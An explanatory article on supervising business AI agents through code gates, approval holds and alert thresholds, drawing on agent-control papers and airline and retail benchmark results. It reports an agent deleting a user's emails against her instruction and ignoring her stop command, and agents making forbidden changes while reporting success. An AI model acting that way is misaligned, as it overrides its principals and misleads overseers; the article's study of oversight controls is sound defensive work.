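# Supervising an automated business agent with explicit rules and human alert thresholds

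## What does it mean to supervise a business agent by rules and alerts?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, without a person directing each step. Companies can give an agent office work that used to need a clerk or a manager, such as paying staff, buying stock and setting prices. To supervise it by rules and alerts, a company writes down in advance which events a person must see, in a form that software can test, and lets the agent do everything else without review. For example, the software may hold a salary change above 10% until somebody approves it, and send somebody a message after a bad week for revenue.

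Unlike ordinary automation, an agent chooses its own next step. *Building effective agents* (2024), by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which language models and tools follow code paths that a programmer wrote beforehand. In an agent, the model directs the process and decides which tools to use. The programmer of an old payroll script knew every step it could take, but nobody has a complete list of the steps an agent could take. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Kolt, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should report back, or whether it may delegate some of the work to other agents.

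The model in an agent produces only text, so it cannot access a bank account directly. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and the values to fill in, such as "change salary", employee 17, $58,500. Software around the model reads the request, carries it out in the payroll system and returns the result, which the model uses to work out its next request. A gate is code outside the model that inspects the values before the request is carried out, then allows, holds or blocks the action.

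### Three rules in a firm of forty people

Take an invented firm of 40 people that sells kitchen equipment online. Its agent has access to the payroll system, to a payment service for suppliers and to the shop's price list, and it works under three rules:

1. Hold any salary change above 10% for approval.
2. Hold any payment above $5,000 for approval.
3. Alert a person when weekly revenue is more than 10% below its baseline.

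The baseline is the value the firm measures the change against, here $80,000, the average of recent weeks. Each figure in the rules is an alert threshold, the value beyond which a person is alerted. Whether 10% and $5,000 are good thresholds is a statistical question that can wait.

During the yearly pay review, the agent proposes to raise a warehouse supervisor's salary from $52,000 to $58,500. The gate calculates that this is a 12.5% increase and holds the change before it reaches the payroll system. It then alerts the finance manager, who is the reviewer, the person who decides what to do about an alert. Passing a decision from the agent to a reviewer is called escalation. The finance manager knows that the supervisor took over the night shift in January, so she approves the raise, and the gate releases the change. A raise to $56,000, an increase of 7.7%, would have gone through without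 review.

The payment rule works the same way. The agent proposes to pay a packaging supplier $7,400. The gate holds the payment while the finance manager looks up the purchase order. She finds that the firm ordered $4,700 worth of boxes and that somebody swapped two digits, so she rejects the payment before any money leaves the account.

Published designs look much like this, with different numbers. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent for a supermarket chain that needs human approval for every order above $10,000. When the agent prepares an order of $45,000, it suspends the order and sends the supply chain manager a message giving the intended action, the rules that stopped it, and the agent's own reasoning about them. The order goes out only after the manager approves it. The finance manager in the invented firm would need much the same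 information. Without the name of the rule and some account of why the agent proposed the payment, she would have only the amount to go on when deciding whether to approve it.

The revenue rule works differently. On Monday morning, a program adds up last week's sales and gets $70,400, which is 12% below the baseline. The managing director receives an alert, but she has nothing to approve because the week is over. The agent may have raised the prices of forty products on Tuesday or let the best-selling pan run out of stock. The cause may also have been a public holiday, a competitor's sale, or a card-payment fault that lasted a day. The alert is the same in every case, so she has to find out which it was. If the agent's price changes caused the drop, none of them broke a rule, because the firm has no rule about individual prices.

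### Before the act and after it

The salary and payment rules are action rules, which check an action before the agent takes it, so the gate can stop it. The revenue rule is an outcome rule, which checks a measured result and can trigger only after that result is available.

Auditors have long made the same distinction between preventive and detective controls. In the latest revision of its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tells federal managers to give priority to preventive controls. The example shows why, since the $7,400 never left the account, but the director cannot recover the $9,600 of missing sales by reading about it. Kolt writes that monitoring in general "identifies problems. It does not penalize or prevent them." Bandara and colleagues also say that checking afterwards provides accountability but not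 prevention, and they think this matters most when nobody can undo the action.

One advantage of outcome rules over action rules is that they require less foresight. To write the payment rule, somebody at the firm had to think of large payments as a danger. The revenue rule triggers on anything that moves revenue far enough, including causes nobody at the firm had imagined. It therefore also triggers on public holidays, when a change in revenue is normal. An alert about something that was in order is a false alarm, and an outcome rule will produce some of these however well the agent behaves.

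An outcome rule can also restrict what the agent does next. For example, it could freeze all further price changes by the agent until the director has looked at the figures. The freeze can't change last week's results, but it limits how much a bad pricing decision can cost the firm next week.

### Notifying, holding and blocking

A rule pairs a condition with a consequence. Usually, the rule either notifies a person and lets the action proceed, holds the action until a person decides, or blocks it regardless of what the agent or the reviewer says at the time. The value at which blocking starts is called a hard limit. The kitchen firm has no hard limit so far, but it could add one for payments above $50,000 so that even a hurried finance manager couldn't approve them.

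*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide control of agents, specifies what happens to an action held for approval. The action continues if approved and ends if rejected. If nobody answers, it either ends or stays on hold, depending on how the company has configured it, so silence never counts as consent. This is cautious, but it means the firm pays its rent late if the finance manager is on holiday when a $6,000 payment needs approval.

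Approving an agent's request can mean allowing a single transaction or expanding what the agent is permitted to do. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol paper, uses the example of an invented company whose agent may pay up to $5,000 without approval. A proposal to pay $50,000 to a new vendor needs approval from the manager who gave the agent its authority and, because it exceeds $25,000, from a second person. Their approval covers only that payment, and the agent's limits stay the same. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how Salesforce has connected an NVIDIA agent runtime to the chat program Slack, where a team member can approve an agent's request for additional permissions. This approval changes what the agent can reach. A reviewer who mistakes the second kind of approval for the first could raise an agent's limit when she means to allow only one payment.

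The kitchen firm allows any action that no rule mentions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a harmless list, and sends the rest to a person. Its designers sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do. Sending unlisted actions to a person is safer when something unexpected comes up, but it produces more requests, and people who get too many start to approve them by reflex. Companies can also vary the limit by type of action. The policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) returns one of three verdicts (allow, send to human review, deny) and has a separate limit in rupees for each class of action.

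### Where the idea comes from, and what software changes

Supervision by rules and alerts predates AI. In most firms of any size, a team leader may approve small purchases, a department head larger ones, and the directors anything beyond that. Banks and treasurers have long wanted two signatures on large payments. Under reporting by exception, managers read only the figures that depart from plan by more than an agreed amount. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of each action, and proposes the same for agents. Under its proposal, an agent acts within its limits, asks when it reaches the boundary, and outside the limits either escalates the matter or does nothing.

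The written standards for human staff could almost serve as a specification for the kitchen firm. GAO tells managers to divide responsibilities so that no one person controls all critical stages of a process, to give each user only the functions the job requires, and to consider software that notifies the right people of an irregularity. The two signatures can also be digital. In *Provable Compliance* (2026), a companion to the protocol with the $5,000 limit, a file of bank payments needs two approvers, and both must approve the same digital fingerprint of the file. If anyone alters a payment after the first approval, the fingerprints no longer match and no money moves.

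The old arrangements assumed a human subordinate. A spending limit of $5,000 per invoice worked partly because a clerk can process only so many invoices in a day. An agent isn't held to that pace, so the same limit lets it spend far more than the clerk could. A person also can't check everything at that volume. Kolt points out that heavy reliance on human oversight is impractical at this speed and defeats the purpose of using an agent.

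The clerk also had something to lose. An employee who notices that nobody checks payments below $5,000 could still lose a job and a reputation, and possibly get a criminal record, for taking advantage of it. Kolt finds that the usual incentives, such as performance pay, penalties and dismissal, do not work on software that has no stake in money or freedom. Giving an agent such a stake could make things worse, because an agent with its own finances to protect would have a conflict of interest with its owner. He adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence, not motive. The threat of dismissal would not have stopped an agent from misreading $4,700 as $7,400. Still, without an employee's caution as a second safeguard, the owner has to rely more on the written limit.

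Under an old maxim of agency law, the law of people who act on behalf of others, an agent may not pass on their authority without the consent of the principal, the person they act for. Kolt notes an exception for emergencies in which the agent cannot reach the principal, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes another for purely mechanical tasks. The maxim does not bind an AI agent, which is not an agent in the legal sense, yet an AI agent can create further agents at machine speed and in numbers that no person could review. The kitchen firm therefore has to decide for itself whether its agent may delegate, and make its three rules apply to anything its agent delegates to.

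Software has one clear advantage over the clerk because it can automatically record everything it does in detail. Few employees would accept that level of recording.

### The case for the method

Rules of this sort take little computation, because the gate only compares two numbers. They also reserve human attention, which is scarcer, for the exceptions. If the agent makes 300 changes and payments in a week and eight of them exceed a limit, the finance manager reviews only those eight.

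Explicit rules are also easy to read. The owner of the firm, its accountant and a tax inspector can all understand "hold any payment above $5,000" without knowing anything about language models. They can argue about whether the figure should be $3,000, and changing it takes a minute. The rules can also be tested before the agent runs. The policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* comes with twelve test cases, and a reference program that reproduces its logic gets all twelve right. These tests show that the logic does what its designers intended, but they don't show whether the ceilings are set at the right amounts. Nobody can test an instruction to "be careful with large payments" even to that extent. After a payment, an auditor who has the amount and the rule can work out what the gate should have done and compare it with the log.

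The strongest argument for this method is that it does not depend on the agent's good intentions or good judgment. The gate checks only the amount, so it holds the $7,400 payment whether the agent misread an invoice, was fooled by a forged one, or was pursuing a goal the firm never gave it.

Bandara and colleagues disagree with this approach. They argue that people comply more reliably with rules they have internalised than with rules others enforce on them, and they think the same should hold for agents. In their design, the model itself reads the rules and reasons about them before each consequential action, so the $10,000 limit depends on the model applying it. They acknowledge that the same question can get a different answer on another run, that the model does not internalise rules as people do, and that hostile text in its input can manipulate it. Their evaluation consists of four scenarios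 from one supply-chain system, which is far too few to show that the model would stop at $10,000 every time. A model that reasons about the rules may well avoid some pointless escalations, and a firm could use it alongside the gate. But a firm that replaced the gate with the model's reasoning would lose the gate's main advantage, which is that it applies the limit every time.

That property holds only if the agent has no way around the rule. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive of Basware writes that "instructions are not a control" and that an agent's real limits are set by what it has permission to access. His example is an agent that needs to read a supplier's record but has no reason to change the bank details on it. Basware sells invoice software, so he has an interest in the subject, but he is right. If the kitchen firm's agent also has a login to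 the bank's website, it can pay the $7,400 there without triggering the payment rule.

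## How is a rule written so that software enforces it, and does that help?

The kitchen firm can apply its salary rule in two ways. It can add a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "ask before changing any salary by more than 10%", which the model reads along with the rest of its input. Or it can put the same condition into a gate, where ordinary code checks every request the model writes. The results look the same as long as the model follows the rule.

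### An instruction that got lost

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw started deleting email from Summer Yue's inbox, although she had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research. She ran the agent on a Mac mini at home, and it had followed the same instruction during weeks of practice on a small test inbox.

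Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces the researcher's own account from her posts and screenshots on X. She used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. The agent had deleted or archived hundreds of messages by the time she killed its processes.

Yue's own diagnosis is that her instruction was lost during a step called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software around the model replaces the older parts with a shorter version. Her test inbox was too small to trigger this, but her real one was big enough. The agent's account is even weaker evidence than her diagnosis. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said it did and admitted violating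 it, but her question had just repeated the instruction.

The agent then wrote the rule into its memory file as a "hard rule". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in this file survives compaction, so the model should still see the rule. But the rule is only text, and the model may not follow it. According to the same article, readers also told Yue that OpenClaw has a plain "stop" command in its code. Such a command doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgment.

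Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the incident that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary. If a gate had held every deletion until Yue approved it, the length of the conversation wouldn't have mattered, because the gate would not have taken the conversation as input.

### From proposed call to verdict

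Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The arguments are the values the model filled in. The function doesn't call a language model or change the database, so the same request against the same records always gets the same verdict. The kitchen firm's gate needs a third verdict, hold, but otherwise works the same way.

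When the agent proposed raising the warehouse supervisor's salary to $58,500, the gate looked up employee 17 in the payroll records, found a current salary of $52,000 and held the request. The agent received this message instead of the tool's result: "held, change of 12.5% exceeds 10%, sent to finance manager".

The gate looks up the old salary itself. If it took that figure from the agent's request, an agent that wrongly gave it as $55,000 would get its raise through as a change of 6.4%. The message includes a reason because an agent that receives only "error" may well send the same request again. With the reason, it can check its own figures for a mistake or do other work until the manager answers.

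*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a whole agent system built around this separation. The model only proposes actions, and the host application authorises and executes them. The paper claims that this makes an agent easier to control and inspect, but not that it makes the agent safe.

### Rule 1 as code

"Hold any salary change above 10% for approval" takes one line to write in English. In code it takes more:

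```
when the agent calls change_salary(employee, new):

    old = current pay of employee, from the payroll system

    if the payroll system does not answer:    BLOCK "cannot read current pay"
    if new lacks amount, currency or period:  BLOCK "incomplete request"
    if old is empty:                          HOLD  "new hire, no old salary"
    if new.currency differs from old.currency: HOLD "change of currency"
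    if new.period differs from old.period:    HOLD  "change of pay period"
    if 10 x |new.amount - old.amount| > old.amount:

HOLD  "change above 10%"
    otherwise:                                ALLOW
```

Five of the six tests deal with cases that the English sentence doesn't cover. The first two are for missing data. When a record is missing, a carelessly written program skips the comparison and allows the action.

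*Think Before You Act: Decision Gate for LLM Agents* (2026), which is by a different team from the Bandara and colleagues paper with the same main title, reports the same problem in telephone support. It describes how JevAct, a checking system for agents, uses a language model to turn a written policy into checks. One check concerned roaming, which matters only to customers who are travelling. Unless the prompt stated that a condition is not ruled out just because nobody has discussed it, the check appeared settled even when nobody had asked the customer about travel.

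A new hire has no old salary, so there is no percentage change to check. The code above holds every starting salary for human review, which suits a firm that hires three people a year. A firm that hires every week might store signed job offers in a database and have the gate compare each proposed salary with the offer.

Currency is easy to overlook. If the agent changes a salary from 52,000 dollars to 52,000 pounds, the calculated change is zero. The gate could convert one currency into the other, but then it needs an exchange rate, a source for the rate and a date, and a 9.5% raise may cross the limit because the rate moved overnight. Holding the change avoids these problems. Comparing the numbers alone also fails when the pay period changes, since $4,500 a month and $54,000 a year are the same salary.

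The last test contains the rule itself, and even this line involves choices. The vertical bars make the test ignore the direction of the change, so the gate also holds a pay cut of 12%. The firm said "above 10%", so a raise of exactly 10%, to $57,200, should go through, and with the line as written it does. If a programmer instead divides the new salary by the old one and subtracts 1, the result on most computers is 0.10000000000000009, which is more than 0.1, so the gate will hold a raise that the rule permits. The code compares the new salary only with the current one, so it doesn't catch harm that builds up from permitted steps, such as two raises of 9% in the same month.

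### Rule languages

A firm with three rules can write each by hand. For larger collections, researchers have built small languages in which every rule has the same parts. One of the best known is AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes it as a language of triggers, predicates and enforcement. The trigger is the event that makes the system check the rule, here a call to the salary tool. The predicate is the condition to test, a change above 10%, and the enforcement is the action taken if the condition is true, holding the call. An auditor can then list every rule that a payment triggers without reading the rest of the program. Another system, Progent, restricts what an agent may call through rules about tools and their arguments.

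Most rules in use are simple. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives three typical ones: refuse a transfer above a certain amount, let the agent use only the tools on a list, and ask the user before any deletion. Checking each rule requires only the current call and, at most, a flag from earlier in the session. Rules about a whole sequence of calls are harder to write this way. Kekatos and colleagues also complain that developers rewrite each policy from scratch for every application, in code that is hard to audit or reuse.

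A rule can fail at its trigger, before the software tests the predicate. "Ask me before deleting anything" requires the system to know which tools delete things, and an agent may have hundreds of tools from different suppliers. Yan had a language model sort tools by what they do, using their names, descriptions and input formats, and compared the results with labels from three people. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model identified the main action correctly for 90.0%, but the full set of actions for only 69.0%. Yan deliberately chose difficult tools, so the model may do better on an ordinary set. If a tool called "tidy folder" also deletes files but its label omits this, the deletion rule never triggers. A small firm with a dozen tools can avoid this problem by labelling them by hand.

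### When rules conflict or the gate fails

Two rules can apply to the same action and give different verdicts. Reddy and colleagues run their gates in a fixed order and stop at the first rejection. Because their gates can only allow or reject, the order affects only the reason the agent receives. If a gate can also hold an action for approval, the order can change the outcome. Suppose the kitchen firm adds its hard limit of $50,000 and the agent proposes to pay $60,000. The payment exceeds both the $5,000 threshold, which would hold it, and the hard limit, which would block it. If the system stops at the first matching rule and the $5,000 rule comes first, the finance manager can approve a payment that the firm wanted nobody to approve.

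When rules conflict, Yan's system applies the most restrictive one, which solves this problem but makes exceptions awkward. The rule that holds payments above $5,000 would always override a separate rule allowing the monthly rent of $6,000, so the firm has to write the exception into the $5,000 rule.

The gate is also a program, and it can crash or lose its connection to the records. The designer has to decide in advance whether the action then goes ahead. If a gate raises an error in Reddy and colleagues' system, the system records the error and still carries out the call, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. Yan's system sends the user a question after a technical failure, a missing rule or an uncertain classification. Jin and colleagues recommend blocking the action if nobody can undo its side effects.

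JevAct makes another exception so that its gate cannot block the agent indefinitely. The gate sends a doubtful database change back to the agent at most twice, then carries out the next proposal without checking it. With this gate, an agent at the kitchen firm that insisted on paying $7,400 could do so on its third attempt, so the gate works as strong advice rather than a hard limit.

Letting the call through when the gate is down makes sense on a benchmark, where a false block lowers the score and a wrong booking harms nobody. With salaries and payments, a wrong call does more harm than a blocked one. If the gate is down for an hour, a blocked payment goes out an hour late, while a wrong payment may never be recovered. The firm could still let the agent keep reading the price list in the meantime.

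### What exactly did the reviewer approve?

Suppose the finance manager approves the raise to $58,500 and the system records "salary change for employee 17: approved". The agent then resends the request, perhaps after a lost connection, but swaps two digits and writes $85,500. A gate that checks only whether employee 17 has an approved salary change will let the second request through.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact values that the reviewer saw, as in the earlier example of a bank file, where two approvers had to approve the same digital fingerprint. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the circumstances of the decision. Its system stores each approval with a fingerprint of the thing approved, a copy of the evidence the reviewer saw, and the version of the policy that applied at the time. Just before an irreversible action, a small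 program compares the pending action with this record. If anything has changed since the approval, the program blocks the action and sends the decision back for review. If a reviewer corrects the request instead of accepting or rejecting it, the record holds the original request, the correction, and the corrected version.

The program accepts an approval only once per transaction, so the agent can't make two payments on one approval. If the payment service fails after the approval, the program retries the payment with an identifier derived from the approval record. A payment service that supports such identifiers can distinguish a retry from a second payment.

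Companies needed less of this enforcement when people did the work. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the person who approved a change to a program usually also held the login that made it, so the action couldn't differ from what was approved. An agent may hold the login while somebody else approves in another window. Their system therefore gives the login for the final action only to the program that checks the record. They note that popular coding agents usually run commands where they can access the user's own credentials, which leaves the same gap as the kitchen firm's bank login.

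*Guarded Commits* presents a design and a feasibility test. It tests the plan checker on synthetic plans with planted faults, such as a missing approval step, and the checker rejected every faulty plan. The paper also reconstructs approval records from 271,035 traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. It does not compare the system with an approval process in actual use.

### Four gates at an airline

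Most of the evidence on whether gates improve an agent's work comes from one benchmark, tau2-bench. The agent handles customer service for a fictional company and is given the company's written policy. It talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to read and change a database. At the end, the benchmark checks whether the database is in the right state.

The airline part of the benchmark suits this question because its tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket that the customer may not cancel, the booking system processes the cancellation without an error, and the agent reports that all went well. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures they observed were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error, so someone watching only for error messages would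 have missed them. Silent failures also include mistakes that break no rule, such as booking the wrong flight.

They wrote four gates by hand from the airline's policy. One blocks cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify under the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already flown. Another blocks baggage changes that would charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy. A third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks any change to a record that the agent hasn't read in that session. They ran all 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without, using OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini as the agent.

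The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates and 105 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Five runs per task is a small sample, but a repeat of the experiment with fifteen new runs per task showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent with gates, as the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

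The gain appeared mainly in the 26 tasks where at least one gate rejected a request, as would be expected if the gates caused it. The success rate in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

In one task, the customer lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The runs with gates solved it 16 times out of 16, across several models and settings, while no setup without gates solved it more than once in 16. The gate looks up the booking in the database, so the customer's lie doesn't affect whether it allows the cancellation.

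An agent can still fail a task after the software correctly blocks an action. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection, never found a permitted way to help the customer, and failed all five times.

The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues checked every rejection against the benchmark's model solution and calculated each gate's precision, the share of its rejections that stopped something really wrong:

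| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate blocked 20 legitimate changes for every wrong one, although the same people wrote it from the same policy document, using the same method, as the perfect cancellation gate. Code applies a rule the same way every time, so it also repeats any mistake in the rule. A firm that writes such a rule should review the first few dozen requests the rule blocks before relying on it.

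According to the paper, the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the total gain. Removing the cancellation gate from a set of five candidate gates lowered success by just 2 points. Removing any one of the other four instead raised success by 3 to 6 points, even in the case of the passenger gate, which never blocked anything wrongly.

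With a stronger model, gpt-5.2, the same four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the experiment, so the gain could be close to zero. The stronger model still made requests that broke the rules, and the gates rejected a request in 43 of 250 runs. The gates made results worse on three tasks. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would attempt a forbidden cancellation.

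Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether stating the same four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. They argue that it couldn't have helped with the lying customer, because there the model is mistaken about the facts and not about the rule, but they cannot say whether it would have helped with honest customers. They wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, and the second round only reran those tasks. Part of the gain may come from the reason in the rejection message, which works as a hint to the agent.

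The gates did not help where tools already check requests themselves. In the retail part of tau2-bench, for example, trying to cancel a shipped order returns an error and changes nothing. On eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 of 64 runs without gates to 37 of 64 with them, partly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate test of tool use, a gate rejected nothing in 200 entries. The kitchen firm should therefore first find out what its payroll system already refuses. If the system has a setting for the largest permitted salary change, that setting enforces Rule 1 without a gate.

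### A study that found no effect

Im tested gates on the same benchmark and found no significant benefit. The study covered 50 airline and 40 retail tasks with two models, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1, in 2,160 conversations. It counted forbidden changes, meaning changes to the database in tasks where the right answer was to change nothing. Without gates, these occurred in 19.3% of the airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones. Adding gates did not reduce them significantly in either domain with either model. The clearest trend was toward worse results with gates, for gpt-4.1 on the retail tasks. There, 17 conversations that had gone right without gates went wrong with them, and only 4 that had gone wrong went right, but this difference was also not significant after correction for the number of tests.

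The word "gate" means different things in the two studies. Reddy's gates are short programs that look up the booking in the database. In Im's study, another language model, gpt-4.1-mini, decided whether a change was justified. It couldn't see the database, and instead of the full conversation it received a digest of the latest 20 messages, each cut off after 800 characters. If the digest was too long, it was reduced to 8 messages.

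Im traced two failed retail conversations. In one, a customer legitimately asked to change a pending order, but the word "pending" appeared at character 950 of the tool's answer, past the cutoff. The checking model rejected the change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the order's status, and the system ended the conversation. In the other, the customer had proved her identity, but that part had dropped out of the digest, so the checking model rejected her requests for lack of proof. Tool answers exceeded 800 characters in 59.4% of retail cases, compared with 27.5% for the airline, which fits the poorer result in retail. Im did not repair the digest and rerun the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the effect the missing text explains.

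Only the strictest of these gates could block a change. In the mildest version, the system recorded the objection and made the change anyway. In the next, the agent could revise up to twice, and then its last draft went through even if the checking model rejected it. The tests also used fewer runs than Reddy's, with three per task for each model, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

Im's result is therefore weak evidence against the kind of gate the kitchen firm needs, but fairly good evidence that a gate is no more reliable than the records it reads. Rule 1 would fail the same way if it took the old salary from a summary of the conversation.

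The study also gives a reason not to rely on reading transcripts afterwards. Two people confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, but a language model that judged the transcripts, as many companies use to check their agents, passed all 11. The conversations were polite, and the agents said that everything had gone well. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. For this to work, someone has to specify beforehand which requests should lead to a change, which is easier for "customer asks for a refund after 90 days" than for most messages a business receives.

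### Newer models

The JevAct study covers more recent models. Its gate combines code, which checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records, with a second model that answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. Six models worked through the 50 airline tasks three times each, with and without the gate:

| Agent model | Solved at least once, without → with | Solved all three times, without → with |
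|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% → 82% | 36% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% → 92% | 72% → 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% → 70% | 48% → 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68% → 66% | 42% → 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% → 90% | 74% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% → 90% | 68% → 66% |

Each task counts for two percentage points, so several of these differences amount to a single task. The gain is largest for GPT-4.1, the oldest of the six models. Claude Opus 4.6 seldom proposed anything forbidden. The gate sent back only 0.08 of its requests per run, or about one every twelve runs, so it could do little to raise the success rate.

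A smaller test with GPT-4.1 measured the parts of the gate separately. The success rate was 50% without the gate, 57.1% with only the questions to the second model, 68% with only the code checks, and 72% with the full gate. This agrees with Reddy's finding that simple programs with access to the records provide much of the benefit, though the exact figures are uncertain because the test used one run of 50 tasks.

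The same test included a placebo that sent back every change once without checking it, and success stayed at 50%. So GPT-4.1 gained from the content of the checks, not just from a second chance. gpt-oss-120b apparently gained only from the second chance. In a further test with three runs per task, sending back every change, or some at random, raised the share of tasks it completed in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the real gate did.

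JevAct's best results came from telephone support, where even Claude Opus 5.5 improved, from 74.6% to 82.5% of tasks solved all three times. These results are less relevant here because the check added for those tasks guarded against giving up too early rather than breaking a rule. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

These experiments measure whether the agent finishes its task, but a firm may want a gate to stop rare violations. If one in a thousand of the payments an agent proposes is forbidden, the firm will want that payment stopped, even though the gate's effect on the agent's success rate will be too small to measure. A benchmark of 50 tasks can't show how well a gate handles such rare cases.

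### What software can decide

Reddy and colleagues limit their claim to rules that software can decide from the current records and the arguments of the call. They say that rules requiring legal interpretation or human judgment need other mechanisms. The airline's cancellation policy illustrates this limit. In the version that the JevAct developers worked from, a customer may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is in business class, or if insurance covers the reason. Software can look up the first three conditions, but the fourth depends partly on the customer's account of the reason, which no database field can confirm.

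Even people find it hard to apply such documents consistently. In Im's study, two people read the same airline and retail policies and judged whether the agent had complied in each of 120 conversations. They agreed on 65% of the conversations at first, and on 74% after they met and narrowed the question to whether the final result complied. They had agreed from the start on whether the agent handled the request correctly in 84% of the conversations. Im suggests turning each clause of a policy into a separate test wherever possible and marking the clauses that remain open to interpretation.

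The gate also can't enforce a clear clause if nobody keeps the records needed to check it. The kitchen firm might want to hold any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past week. The gate can check this if the supplier database stores the date of each change, but not if it stores only the current details. Kekatos and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied general rules, such as "no payment without an earlier approval", to recorded runs of agents. The main set of recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, and 79.2% of the harmless runs in the banking tasks.

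Even with complete records and correct rules, an agent can make mistakes that break no rule. The JevAct developers examined 260 proposed changes from their development runs, of which 101 were wrong. In 42 of those, the questions derived from the policy turned up no violation. The questions covered what the airline permits, but the agent had proposed permitted changes that the customer hadn't asked for. In the kitchen firm, a 5% raise for the wrong employee would pass Rule 1 for the same reason.

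Software can't directly test whether something is "reasonable" or done "in good faith." Suppose the firm lets its agent pay customers reasonable compensation for late deliveries. A gate can hold any payment above $100 until the finance manager decides whether it is reasonable. The agent still decides on smaller payments, so the gate would let it pay a customer $90 because a $15 whisk arrived a day late.

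## How should the alert threshold be set?

The $100 limit on compensation is a guess, and so are the 10% and the $5,000 in the kitchen firm's first rules. Every such threshold produces some false alarms and some misses. Before switching a rule on, a firm that knows how much its figures normally vary can estimate how many of each to expect.

### Baseline, window and normal variation

The week with $70,400 in revenue triggers Rule 3 because it is 12% below the recent average. But if the firm took $74,000 the week before, revenue fell by only 4.9%. And if it took $66,000 in the same week last year, revenue rose by 6.7%. All of these comparisons are correct, so a programmer can't implement "alert when revenue falls by more than 10%" without knowing which one to use.

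The rule also needs a time window. Suppose a card-payment fault halves Wednesday's sales and the other days are normal. Sales for the week fall by only 7%, so a weekly rule wouldn't trigger. A daily rule would trigger that evening, but also on some ordinary quiet days.

How often ordinary variation triggers an alert depends on its size, usually measured by the standard deviation, a typical distance between a single value and the average. If the values follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. If a firm's weekly revenue has a standard deviation of 2%, chance will practically never produce a 10% fall, so a 10% threshold gives almost no false alarms but would also miss a lasting loss of 5%. If the standard deviation is 10%, chance alone triggers the same alert about eight times a year.

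### Rule 3 in numbers

The kitchen firm sells $80,000 worth of goods a week, or about $11,400 a day. Assume that daily revenue is normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 12%. Assume also, generously, that each day is independent of the last and that the firm knows its true average.

A daily alert set at a 20% drop would produce about 17 false alarms over 365 days. A 20% drop is 20/12 = 1.67 standard deviations below the average, and in a normal distribution, 4.8% of days fall below that point.

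Suppose the agent's price changes reduce average revenue by 15%. A day then triggers the alert if its revenue is at least 5 points below the new average. That is 0.42 standard deviations, and 34% of days are at least that low. The chance that seven days in a row all stay above the limit is 0.66⁷, or just under 6%, so the alert comes within a week about 94% of the time.

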